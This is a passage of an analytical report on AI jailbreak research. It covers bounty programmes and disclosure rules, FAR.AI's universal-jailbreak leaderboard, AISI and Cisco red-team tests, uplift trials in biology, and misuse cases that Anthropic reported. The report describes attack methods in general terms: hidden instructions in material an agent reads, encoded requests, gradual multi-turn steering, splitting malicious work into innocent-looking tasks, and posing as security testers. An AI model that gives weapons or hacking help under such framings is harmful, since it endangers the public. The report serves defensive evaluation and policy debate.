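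In 44 simulated workplaces, participants attacked agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email or a shopping site. In more than 62,000 attempts, an agent broke its rules, for instance by showing one patient another's medical records. The participants succeeded in 5.7% of sessions when they attacked through the chat itself and in 27.1% when they hid instructions in material that the agent would read. The second kind of attack, called indirect prompt injection, is a serious problem, but the user is often its victim, and the attacker may be a stranger who wrote a web page or an email. Some tasks involved misuse, such as getting a model to write malicious code or a scam, but the contest did not test help with biological or chemical weapons.

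The contest's main product was a benchmark of 4,700 successful attacks, which the organisers planned to keep private so that developers couldn't train on it. When it was tested on 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest, most agents broke most of their rules within 10 to 100 attempts. Developers can use such a benchmark to compare versions of a model, but its existence isn't evidence that any of them changed a safeguard because of it.

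In the contest, more capable models were not consistently harder to attack. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o but not correspondingly more robust. This supports the defenders' claim that robustness takes deliberate work and doesn't improve automatically as models become more capable. Attacks that worked on the most robust models also tended to work on less robust ones, so a weakness one company learns about may also exist in its competitors' products.

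### Rules about who may be told

In an AI Frontiers essay criticising the present system, Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) with one developer may prevent a researcher from warning the others. They also object that Anthropic's biology programme requires participants to get the company's permission to discuss even jailbreaks it has already fixed. In older security practice, a researcher would keep quiet for a few months while a company fixed a flaw, and could then publish. Katie Moussouris, who set up Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks in the essay why anyone would sign an NDA for "the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them".

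There is a good reason for secrecy, because publishing a working universal jailbreak for biology before a company has fixed it could help a terrorist. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this, but object that the agreements also protect companies from embarrassment and that the companies grade the reports themselves, often by unpublished criteria. A developer that wants to announce that nobody has found a universal jailbreak has an incentive to decide that a borderline one doesn't count. Anthropic had to make such a judgement about three of the four winners of its demo. It explained its reasoning publicly, which most participants in private programmes can't expect.

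The claim that researchers outside these programmes have no safe way to report a CBRN jailbreak is slightly too strong. In May 2025 Anthropic opened a public form, described on its *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page, for reporting universal jailbreaks related to biological threats. But Anthropic promised no reward for using the form, so researchers have little incentive to put in fifty hours of work.

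Google, Meta and xAI (now called SpaceXAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting flaws. Google argues that fixing jailbreaks requires long-term work across several disciplines. Anthropic's retraining experiment suggests that this isn't true of variations on a known attack, but a flaw in the design of a safeguard can take months to fix. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply.

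Legal risk may be part of the explanation. A company that acknowledges a report creates a record that it knew about a danger, and someone harmed later could use that record in court. But a single unanswered email could also mean that nobody was checking the inbox.

In July 2026, when Fable 5 returned, Anthropic opened a HackerOne programme that lets anyone report a cyber jailbreak without signing an NDA. Researchers can publish once they have agreed the timing with the company, and they can warn other developers whose models have the same weakness, but Anthropic doesn't pay them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the rules are looser than the biology programme's because of pressure on the company after the government's order, since the risks are no smaller in biology. Another reason is that defenders routinely share details of software flaws, while very few people have a legitimate need to know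 how to get weapons advice out of a chatbot.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want every company to run paid programmes all year, publish its grading criteria, and let researchers describe their work in general terms once a fix is in place. In the longer run, they want an independent clearinghouse to grade reports and notify all affected companies and governments at the same time. They would model it on the CERT Coordination Center, which has done similar work for software flaws since 1988. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, already has an agreement that lets its members share information about jailbreaks, but the public doesn't know how much they use it.

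Gleave is not neutral, because his organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for developers. The proposal would still address a real gap. Its main danger is theft, because a clearinghouse would hold working jailbreaks for many companies' models in one place.

### Which programmes changed a deployed safeguard

No bug bounty or red-teaming contest has a complete public record showing that it altered a deployed safeguard. The company would have to publish what outsiders found, what it changed in response, and when the change reached users.

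Anthropic's programmes come closest to showing that bounties and contests helped prevent misuse. Its first bounty supplied attacks that the company used to test the classifiers it deployed on Opus 4, and to show that it could retrain them quickly. The May 2025 bounty probably led to fixes, since the company had remedies ready and good reason to use them. Later red teamers found weaknesses that led to a new design, which Anthropic ran on real traffic for a month. The public demo is a weaker example because, although it gave good evidence of how hard the classifiers were to break, Anthropic's promise to learn from it doesn't show what the company changed.

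Nobody outside OpenAI knows what its biology bounties contributed. The company would probably act on a jailbreak it had paid up to $50,000 for, but the public doesn't know whether it has ever paid the top reward, and if nobody has won it, there may have been little to fix. The DEF CON and Gray Swan contests taught people about weaknesses in general, but there is no public evidence that they changed any company's protection against weapons misuse.

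The clearest case of an outside finding changing a live safeguard came from Amazon's researchers, not from a bounty. After they found a way around Fable 5's cyber classifiers, Anthropic trained a new classifier against that technique and deployed it within three weeks. The public knows about this because a government order forced it into the open. Companies may have made many similar fixes after private reports without disclosing them, so the thin public record probably understates what bounties achieved.

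Outsiders may also become less important as a source of attacks. By October 2026, Anthropic's automated red teaming had met the company's target of finding more than all its bounty participants combined. If so, bounties would be useful mainly as an independent check on what the automated system misses. The NDAs are a bigger problem for that purpose, because a check is worth much less to the public if only the company sees the result.

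## What it takes to break a guarded model

Some outside testers publish their results, which appear to contradict each other mostly because the testers used different attackers and counted different things as success. In July 2026 FAR.AI searched for universal jailbreaks in Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and found none. The UK's AI Security Institute had by then found one in every system it had described testing. Cisco, the networking company, concluded that no chatbot fully resists a persistent user.

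### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI wanted an attack it could run the same way on every company's model. Timm and colleagues broke known jailbreaks down into 67 components. Twenty-three carry the harmful request, and the others add to it, change its form or follow up on the model's answer. The components can form more than 100 million combinations. The researchers drew 1,000 of these at random, and one experienced red teamer assembled another 500 from components that tend to work.

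They tested these on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains. Half were technical requests that outside specialists had reviewed to make sure nobody could easily pass them off as innocent. The other half were plainly harmful. To save money, the researchers tried each combination on eight requests per domain and dropped it if it failed on more than half. The remaining combinations had to pass a similar test on 24 new requests before the researchers tried them on all 72. A combination that worked on at least three-quarters of a domain's requests counted as a universal jailbreak.

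An answer counted as a success only if it passed three automated checks. It had to comply with the request, stay on the attacker's original question, and contain at least half of the harmful details on a list the researchers had prepared.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks in the red teamer's 500 | Average cost per jailbreak in the random search | Estimated cost of finding one, by domain |
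|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found | Over $14,200 in all five |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found | Over $14,200 in all five |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 | $307 to $581, but over $14,200 in biology |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 | $102 to $206, but over $14,200 in biology |

The red teamer hadn't tuned the combinations for any particular model, but 77% of them were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, compared with 6% of the random ones. Timm and colleagues say other developers already run publicly described defences against all these kinds of attack. If so, Google and xAI could have closed most of the gap without any new research.

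Biology is an exception to the headline figures. In FAR.AI's full report, the random search found no universal biology jailbreak in Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the red teamer's combinations produced none in Grok 4.5 either. This contradicts FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which says that $58 was enough to get harmful information out of Grok 4.5 "across every domain we tested". The combinations had produced ten universal biology jailbreaks in the previous version, Grok 4.3, so xAI seems to have improved its biology safeguards while leaving the other domains as weak as before or weaker.

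The biology result is less certain than the others, though, because the automated grader missed many successful attacks. When FAR.AI's staff checked the grader against 600 answers they had labelled by hand, it rarely counted a failed attack as a success, but it missed about 24% of the real successes overall and a third of those in biology. If it missed a third of the successes for every biology jailbreak, one that worked on all 72 requests would score about 67% and fail the test. The misses can't have been that uniform, since the grader did detect the ten jailbreaks in Grok 4.3, but it could still have missed a few in Grok 4.5 or Gemini.

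This matters less for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. The staff also read 200 randomly chosen answers from two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and after a second review counted none as a successful jailbreak, so the grader could not have missed any in that sample.

### Pricing a jailbreak that nobody found

The averages of $58 and $278 are the total FAR.AI spent on the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. An attacker needs only one, so Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost of finding one and confirming that it works. The attacker they imagine tries each combination on eight requests, then tests the promising ones on about a hundred. The estimate also accounts for many successful combinations being minor variations of each other. On this measure, a jailbreak for Gemini 3.1 Pro costs between $307 and $581 in the four domains where the model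 broke. That is still a small sum for someone planning mass murder, but the claim that the model was broken for under $300 holds only for the average.

For Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol there was no jailbreak to divide by. Timm and colleagues instead asked how common universal jailbreaks could be if a search of that size had missed them all. If a fraction $p$ of the combinations work, the chance that $n$ random ones all fail is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance at 5% gives the largest fraction that is reasonably compatible with finding nothing:

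$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With 1,000 combinations, $p$ is about 0.3%. At that rate, an attacker choosing at random would have to test about 330 combinations, on average, to find one that works, which would cost about $14,200. This is a lower bound because the true fraction of combinations that work could be much smaller than 0.3%. If it is zero, this kind of search would fail no matter how much the attacker spent.

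The figure depends more on the size of the search than on the strength of either model. It is the same for Grok 4.5 in biology, and it would have been about ten times as high if FAR.AI had tested ten times as many combinations without success. It covers the price of using the models and assumes that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools.

More importantly, the bound applies only to someone who searches at random through this set of techniques. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses because running them on every request would have cost too much, but they say such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models. A skilled person who adapts in this way might break a model for much less than $14,200.

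### Expert hours

Testers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) pose as attackers, with the developers' cooperation, and measure how long they need to find a universal jailbreak. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 (AI Security Institute, *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet*, 2025), compares their attempts to get help with biological misuse from two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. Breaking the earlier system took ten minutes, because a publicly known jailbreak still worked. Breaking the later one took more than seven hours, and the testers had to invent a new method. The institute expects a novice would need far longer.

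That is about a fortyfold increase in effort, and it is the best published evidence that safeguards against biological misuse improved as companies began deploying classifiers. AISI attributes the increase to extra layers of protection, including Anthropic's classifiers and OpenAI's newer safety training, and to greater efforts to find and fix universal jailbreaks. But the two systems are anonymous and may come from different companies, so the comparison doesn't show that any one developer's safeguards became forty times harder to break. Two measurements are also too few to establish a trend.

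Seven hours is also not long. The winners of Anthropic's public demo needed about 50 hours on average, but they faced a different system and weren't all specialists. The institute found that some recent systems still fell to basic, widely available jailbreaks, as Grok and Gemini did in FAR.AI's tests. Even within one model, the testers usually found it much easier to get help with subjects other than biology, partly because a company can block a subject more tightly if few people have an innocent reason to ask about it.

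The institute's 2026 results on hacking fit that pattern. Its testers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI supplied, including multi-step tasks in which the model acted as an agent. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking whether the final version worked.

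The security company Penligent, citing OpenAI's system card, reports that the institute also found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing GPT-5.6 before its launch, some of them within hours. OpenAI reproduced those specific attacks and blocked them before release, but the institute expected further testing to turn up similar ones. The institute had also needed only hours to find its first jailbreak of Claude Fable 5.

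FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Fable 5. This may be partly because it tested the two OpenAI models after OpenAI had fixed the problems the institute reported, but the attackers' skill probably matters more. Even at $1,000 an hour, six hours of an expert's time would cost less than half of FAR.AI's $14,200. Skilled testers using automated tools have also beaten strong classifiers, and Zhu and colleagues confirmed this on classifiers that Anthropic had deployed.

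The two sets of results are compatible if the best safeguards stop people who copy and combine known techniques but not experts who have time to develop new ones. This is roughly what defenders of jailbreak research should expect. It supports their case if most would-be attackers belong to the first group, but much less if an expert will work for an attacker or publish a method that others can use. Both sets of tests, like Anthropic's public demo, left out the account bans that might slow a real attacker.

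### Cisco's test

The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* relays a July 2026 Wall Street Journal story that Cisco's researchers got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns by gradually steering the conversation. Amy Chang, who leads Cisco's AI threat research, said that no model can be completely protected from a user who persists long enough. The article adds that Cisco tested 15 models and that between 8% and 88% of attacks succeeded.

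Together, those statements suggest that up to 88% of attempts to get help with biological weapons succeeded. But the range of success rates and the number of models match an earlier Cisco study that was not about biological weapons. In that study, *Proprietary Problems*, published in May, Conley and Chang (2026) attacked 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI on subjects that included murder, hate speech, profanity and attempts to extract a model's hidden instructions. The newest Claude and GPT models they attacked, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were older than the ones FAR.AI tested.

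Conley and Chang counted each attack separately. An attack that succeeded once on one subject raised Claude's failure rate, even if the same approach worked on nothing else. By that measure, Claude Opus 4.5 failed 11% of the time in multi-turn conversations, and GPT-5.4 failed 25% of the time. Neither figure shows that anyone had a universal jailbreak. FAR.AI would have counted those successes only if a single method worked on three-quarters of a domain.

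The safeguards also differed. Conley and Chang set out to measure the models themselves, and say their results don't describe finished products with content filters. Classifiers that guard against biological weapons also wouldn't block profanity or hate speech. The study therefore mostly tests refusal training on subjects where companies have less reason to invest, and provides little evidence about the layer of protection that defenders of jailbreak research care about most. The July bioweapons test is more relevant, but eliciting some information in five turns is much easier than getting reliable help with a whole project.

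Cisco's work does fill a gap in FAR.AI's, whose attacks were fixed in advance, with at most a scripted follow-up. Cisco's attackers could change their approach as the conversation went on, which made a large difference for some models. Against Google's Gemini 3 Pro, 18% of single prompts and 73% of the longer attacks succeeded. For GPT-5.4, the rate rose from 3% to 25%. Amazon's three Nova models resisted attacks better in long conversations than on single prompts. A company that tests only single prompts could badly misjudge how its model will behave.

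xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast was also much harder to break when it reasoned before answering. The longer attacks succeeded 43% of the time in that setting and 88% of the time when it answered directly. Grok and Gemini had the two worst scores, as they did two months later when FAR.AI tested newer versions. The two groups used different methods, so their agreement on which companies' models are weakest is better evidence than either group's percentages.

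### Results on newer models

0DIN, a security group that collects jailbreaks, reran its collection on three successive Claude models. Hall (2026) reports in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* that 130 of these jailbreaks worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The last figure is a minimum, because the government's order took Fable 5 offline before 0DIN had finished. Even so, the drop suggests that Anthropic had become much better at stopping known attacks, which is easier than stopping new ones.

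In November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, reported that its investigators had got past the safeguards on four major AI platforms and obtained plans for attacking an electrical grid and building an explosive (Gliha and Freeman, 2026, *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*). This is good evidence that people who aren't specialist red-teamers can still get harmful plans. It is not evidence of universal jailbreaks, and the plans may be wrong or no better than what a search engine would find. Safeguards are also weaker for explosives than for biology, since Timm and colleagues note that developers have put most of their effort into guarding against biological weapons and hacking.

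### What the answers are worth

A jailbreak matters only if the answers it produces are good enough to use. FAR.AI's graders checked whether an answer was specific and relevant, but not whether it was correct, so a detailed set of wrong instructions could have counted as a success.

*Confusion is the Final Barrier* (2025), a paper in the Findings of EMNLP, a large conference on language technology, makes this objection to jailbreak testing in general. It examines whether jailbroken models really know how to commit crimes or only imitate the sound of dangerous text. The researchers tested dangerous knowledge separately from jailbreaking and found that high jailbreak success rates did not correspond to high levels of knowledge. They also found that models acting as judges tended to react to harmful-sounding language. These findings are a strong reason to distrust success rates that rely on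 such judges, but a weaker reason to dismiss the danger, because the most capable models of 2026 know much more than the ones researchers could test in 2025.

Anthropic measured the damage that jailbreaks do to a model's abilities more directly, using GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions with four options each, so guessing would score about 25%. The model normally answered 74.2% correctly. When Cunningham and colleagues put the questions through two kinds of attack that could get past the company's older classifiers, the score fell to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. The first attack removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing, and the second about half.

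More capable models lose less performance when jailbroken. Zhu and colleagues, who also work at Anthropic, measured this loss with 28 jailbreaks, most of them from bug bounty participants and government testers. They tested each one on five Claude models with five sets of science questions. They tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result, since a determined attacker would experiment.

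When jailbroken, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost 33.1% of its score on average, while Claude Opus 4.6, thinking for as long as it could, lost 7.7%. Most of the jailbreaks worked by encoding the request, and the stronger models were better at reading encoded text, so they had more capacity left for the question. Even when jailbroken, Opus 4.6 beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 without a jailbreak on all five sets. An attacker who breaks the best model may therefore do better than one who uses a slightly older model with no safeguards.

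These averages may slightly overstate what an attacker gets, because Zhu and colleagues chose the best way of asking after marking the answers, which someone without the answer key can't do. But they also averaged over all 28 jailbreaks, while a real attacker would pick one that takes away little of the model's ability. The findings are easier to believe because they were inconvenient for Anthropic, which had counted the loss of ability as a point in favour of its safeguards.

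The later results don't really conflict with the earlier GPQA results. Zhu and colleagues found that jailbreaks reduce accuracy more when they add more text to a request, and when questions require several steps of reasoning rather than recall. GPQA Diamond requires the most reasoning of their five question sets, and the attacks that Cunningham and colleagues measured were complicated. Some elaborate attacks still greatly reduce the accuracy of some models, but the loss shrinks as models improve. AISI similarly reports that its universal jailbreaks produce answers almost as accurate as those of an equally capable model without safeguards.

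All of these tests use questions with short, checkable answers, while a weapons project or a cyberattack takes a long series of steps. Zhu and colleagues ran a preliminary experiment in which a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training worked as an agent, and a selection of the jailbreaks cut its performance by 40% on average. But Penligent reports that the UK institute's jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 appeared to preserve the model's performance on public hacking benchmarks, so skilled attackers may not lose as much performance.

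## Whether the safeguards have prevented harm

The defenders' fifth and last premise is that misuse would have been worse without jailbreak research. It is the hardest to test because an attack that a safeguard prevented leaves the same record as one that nobody attempted.

Suppose, as an invented example, ten groups a year seriously try to make a biological weapon with a model's help, and each has a 1% chance of success if the model has no safeguard and a 0.5% chance if it has one. The safeguard would then prevent an average of one attack every twenty years. If each attack would kill a million people, that is an enormous benefit. But the chance of seeing no attack in the first two years is about 82% without the safeguard and 90% with it, so two years without an attack would be almost no evidence of whether the safeguard works.

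The evidence therefore has to be indirect. Companies can count the requests they block, but many people who trigger a filter are innocent or merely curious. They can also count the accounts they ban, though a ban often comes after the user has already got some help. A better sign is attackers switching to other tools or paying more for a working jailbreak, because that means the safeguards are hindering them. The best evidence would be a plotter's notes showing that a model refused, that the plotter found no adequate substitute, and that the plan stalled as a result. Police might find such notes on a seized laptop, but the AI company would see only an account that stopped being used.

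### What models add in biology

A safeguard can prevent only the harm that a model would have made possible, so safeguards cannot have prevented much if models give people little extra ability to cause harm, known as uplift. The largest public trial in a physical laboratory, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), found little uplift. The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus from gene therapy. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off, while the other 76 had the internet but no AI.

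Four people in the AI group completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group. Because so few people finished, the trial could have detected only a large effect. The AI group would have needed about thirteen finishers, or roughly two and a half times the internet group's success rate, for the difference to be statistically significant.

The other measurements mostly favoured the AI group. About 69% of its members grew cells, against 55% of the internet group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. More of them got through 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range is 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have slightly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it.

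The trial also gives some idea of why the models helped so little. They often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and reagents. Participants in both groups rated YouTube their most useful resource, and the AI users' opinion of the models fell over the weeks.

Novices gained much more on tasks they could do at a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult problems in virology and molecular biology, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Experts without AI had attempted four of the eight problem sets, and the novices with AI beat them on three. The models often did better on their own than the novices did with them, which suggests that novices will gain more as they learn to use them.

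In that study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting information with potentially dangerous uses. This may overstate the weakness of the safeguards, because the problems came from benchmarks and much of what the participants needed has legitimate uses. The figure is also better evidence about the refusal training of early 2025 than about the new biology classifiers, because most participants used models without them. Claude Opus 4, the first Anthropic model with the classifiers, came out halfway through the study, and only 11% of participants used it.

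*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that the uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for laboratory work. It adds that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more than novices, since they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. If so, trials on novices understate the danger from the people most likely to succeed. The review also cites newer work in which frontier models accurately guided a user through recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA.

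Estimates of how much any of this raises the risk of an outbreak depend on judgement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, biosecurity experts and people with strong records of prediction estimated that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a repeat of the laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift. The 2025 result is well short of fivefold, but it concerns models now more than a year old.

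### The developers' own trials

Trials of newer models have been smaller, and the models' developers ran most of them. In Anthropic's virology trial of Claude Mythos Preview, PhD-level biologists who used AI wrote protocols that scored 0.64 on average, compared with 0.37 for biologists who had only the internet. Graders judged none of the protocols fully viable.

In June 2026 Anthropic reported tests of Claude Mythos 5 with its safeguards removed. Seven chemists with PhDs planned a new chemical agent with the model's help, and three did so with only the internet. The model gave significant uplift, but the control group was very small. In the biological trial, five teams each had a biologist, an operations expert and someone skilled at using language models. They reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, and the least in acquiring and producing the agent, the steps closest to laboratory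 work. Experts found critical gaps in every plan. Anthropic describes no comparison group for these teams, so the reported uplift is largely their own impression.

In a defensive exercise, six pairs used the model to devise ways to protect rice from an engineered disease. Two of the three pairs of general biologists outperformed all three pairs that included a plant disease specialist. Each pair spent 16 hours on work that graders estimated would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. These results suggest that the model can supply some specialist knowledge, but six pairs are too few to establish this, and nobody tested the methods on rice plants.

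Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as able to help people with basic training make known weapons, though it said it couldn't be fully confident of this. It judged that the model could not replace the few experts able to design new ones, but called that "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that an unguarded Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced groups. This assessment is the main reason to think that biology safeguards now have harm to prevent, but Anthropic sells the safeguarded version, and no laboratory trial has tested the assessment.

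### What models add in hacking

Published evidence on hacking comes more from benchmarks and real cases than from controlled trials. Benchmarks show a steep rise in ability. Anthropic found Mythos 5 far ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at skills such as writing exploits. Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 because its classifiers pass hacking tasks to that model.

When the classifiers work, they therefore limit a hacker using Mythos 5 to the help that Opus 4.8 would give. A criminal who needs only that much help loses very little. The safeguards matter most for work that only a Mythos-level model can do, such as quickly finding new flaws in well-defended software.

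### The misuse that companies have reported

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its programming tool, for espionage. They targeted about thirty organisations and broke into a few. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work. The hackers got around its safeguards by splitting the attack into innocent-looking tasks and pretending to be security testers. Anthropic noticed the activity in September, banned the accounts over the following ten days and warned the victims. The safeguards did not prevent the intrusions, but the monitoring cut the campaign short.

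Other companies reported similar problems at the time. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 malicious networks since February 2024, and that attackers were mostly using AI to speed up old methods. Google reported in November that Gemini had refused to help a hacker linked to China, but the hacker then got help by inventing an innocent reason for the request.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) is the fullest recent account, covering cases the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

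| Who | What they achieved | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage group | Targeted more than 20 organisations, stole mailboxes and a national identity database | Anthropic disrupted the group after it had broken in |
| Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective | Stole more than a terabyte from one technology company | Anthropic banned their accounts after the thefts; one stolen access key worked for about three weeks |
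| Chinese-speaking group that included two students | Targeted about 50 organisations and found new software flaws | Anthropic banned the accounts after some intrusions had succeeded |
| Lone French-speaking hacktivist | Took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions | The campaign ran for a month on stolen keys |
| Iranian malware developer | Built tools for spying on individuals | Claude refused nine in ten openly malicious requests but was less consistent with divided ones |
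| Weapons engineers in Yemen | Wrote guidance software and test-fired a rocket, apparently without success | Safeguards blocked many requests, but not all |
| Russian-speaking criminal seeking an unreleased Claude model | Stole keys from an AI vendor but never reached the model | Every attempt to reach the model failed |

In most of these cases, the attackers got useful help before Anthropic noticed and shut them out. The company doesn't say how much more harm they would have done with continued access. Losing an account may only briefly inconvenience an espionage group with time and money.

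The cases mainly test refusal training and monitoring, and are a poor test of the classifiers that jailbreak researchers helped to improve. All the hacking involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and Anthropic had first built its blocking classifiers to cover biological weapons. Its classifiers for weapons development and high-yield explosives are recent.

They also point to two weaknesses that better classifiers may not fix. First, attackers spread their work across many sessions, so a classifier that judges one exchange at a time can't detect the whole plan. Catching this requires monitoring across conversations, which OpenAI has and Redwood Research recommended. Second, attackers use stolen access keys. A ban then falls on the customer whose key was stolen, and checking that customer's identity doesn't stop the thief. A live classifier still screens the thief's requests, which is a good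 reason to have one.

Anthropic found no malicious use of Fable or Mythos models during this period, apart from one case of illicit distillation, in which someone trains another model on a better model's answers. Defenders can point to this as a sign that strong safeguards work. But Fable 5 had been on general sale for only about two of the eight months, and attackers who could already steal a terabyte of data with Opus had little reason to spend days trying to jailbreak Fable. Anthropic could also have missed some misuse.

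Biological misuse is one of the seven areas Anthropic covered. WDBO, a US radio station, reported that the activity the company blocked included research that could have led to biological weapons. Of the published cases, this is the closest to the harm that defenders worry about most. Vaccine researchers and people planning attacks can ask similar questions, so such a blocked request may or may not have been the start of an attack.

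### Eleven months without the classifiers

Anthropic also accidentally ran something like an experiment. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the biology classifiers did not run from May 2025 until April 2026 on the platforms where contractors rate and converse with its models. About 50,000 people had access, and most could hold open-ended conversations. The setting that turned off blocking also turned off logging of flagged exchanges.

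Once Anthropic found the gap, it had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message the contractors had sent. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from red teaming. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, only a few conversations on subjects with both harmful and harmless uses.

This suggests that attempts at biological misuse are rare among people who aren't looking for an opportunity, and a critic could take it as evidence that the classifiers had little to stop. But attempts could still be common enough to matter. By the same reasoning that FAR.AI used for its jailbreak searches, finding no attacker among 50,000 people is compatible with a rate of up to about 3 in 50,000, which would be 6,000 people among 100 million users. The contractors were also working on platforms run by their employers,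 and few terrorists would have known that the filters were off.

The eleven-month gap weakens the claim that resistance to jailbreaks determined how safe the system was. Anthropic acknowledges that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of its vendors. During the gap, applying for such a job may have been an easier way past the biology classifiers than finding a universal jailbreak. In a separate incident, contractors obtained a key that gave access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks without any blocking by biology classifiers. Anthropic thinks the eleven-month gap is very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, but now thinks it more likely that there are other gaps it doesn't know about.

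### Attackers who go elsewhere

The displacement objection, that an attacker whom one model refuses can turn to another, is strongest for open-weight models.

*Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026), a study for FAR.AI, tested the protections built into DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. The model refused every harmful request made directly, but three simple attacks succeeded between 98% and 100% of the time in every domain, including CBRN weapons and hacking. The fastest attack took about 15 minutes and reused a jailbreak posted on social media for an earlier DeepSeek model. The slowest took two and a half hours. The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

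These figures somewhat understate the problem, because Struppek and colleagues attacked the model through DeepSeek's own service, where the company could add filters and ban users. Someone who downloads the model avoids both and can retrain it until it stops refusing. By contrast, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol that cost less than an estimated $14,000.

The defenders reply that the most capable models have safeguards, so an attacker who switches gets a worse assistant. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro in April 2026 and estimated that the Chinese model was about eight months behind the leading American ones. DeepSeek's own figures implied a gap of only about two months. CAISI's estimate is more reliable because it chose its tests in advance and included some that the public can't see.

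The gap depends on the subject. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 32% of difficult hacking problems, while GPT-5.5 solved 71%. On expert-level science questions, they scored 74% and 79%, respectively. Displacement is therefore a stronger objection in biology than in hacking, at least for the knowledge that such tests measure. Mythos-level models have since surpassed earlier models in both fields.

OpenAI thought GPT-5 was capable enough to need its two-stage biology monitor. About eight months after GPT-5's release, anyone could download DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which CAISI found has similar general ability and whose safeguards fail in 15 minutes. If OpenAI's caution was justified, guarding GPT-5 delayed wide access to that level of help by less than a year. If it wasn't, there was less harm to prevent.

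The value of a delay of some months depends on how other people use it. In cybersecurity, defenders with early access to a stronger model can find and patch flaws before attackers have a comparable one. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected companies for this purpose. In biology, the extra time helps only if governments and companies use it to improve measures such as checks on synthetic DNA orders or the supply of vaccines, which take longer than patching software.

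The behaviour of real attackers gives some support to both sides. The criminals in Anthropic's cases went to great trouble to steal access to Claude even though open-weight models were free, which suggests they found Claude better. They may also have wanted the free computing power that comes with a stolen key, so this isn't conclusive. But one Chinese developer of software for suppressing air defences ran a model on his own network alongside Claude, and the engineers in Yemen had already built a simulation toolkit that worked without Claude. Losing Claude would set back attackers like these but probably wouldn't end their projects.

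Displacement also affects how developers judge new releases. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial of whether Reflection's new model, Beam, helped novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus more than Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model, did. The trial involved no laboratory work, and its results were not statistically significant. Such a comparison is a reasonable measure of the harm that one release adds, but if every developer relies on it, each can add a little risk and still pass its own test, and the next model will be compared against a higher baseline.

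### What the biology safeguards cost

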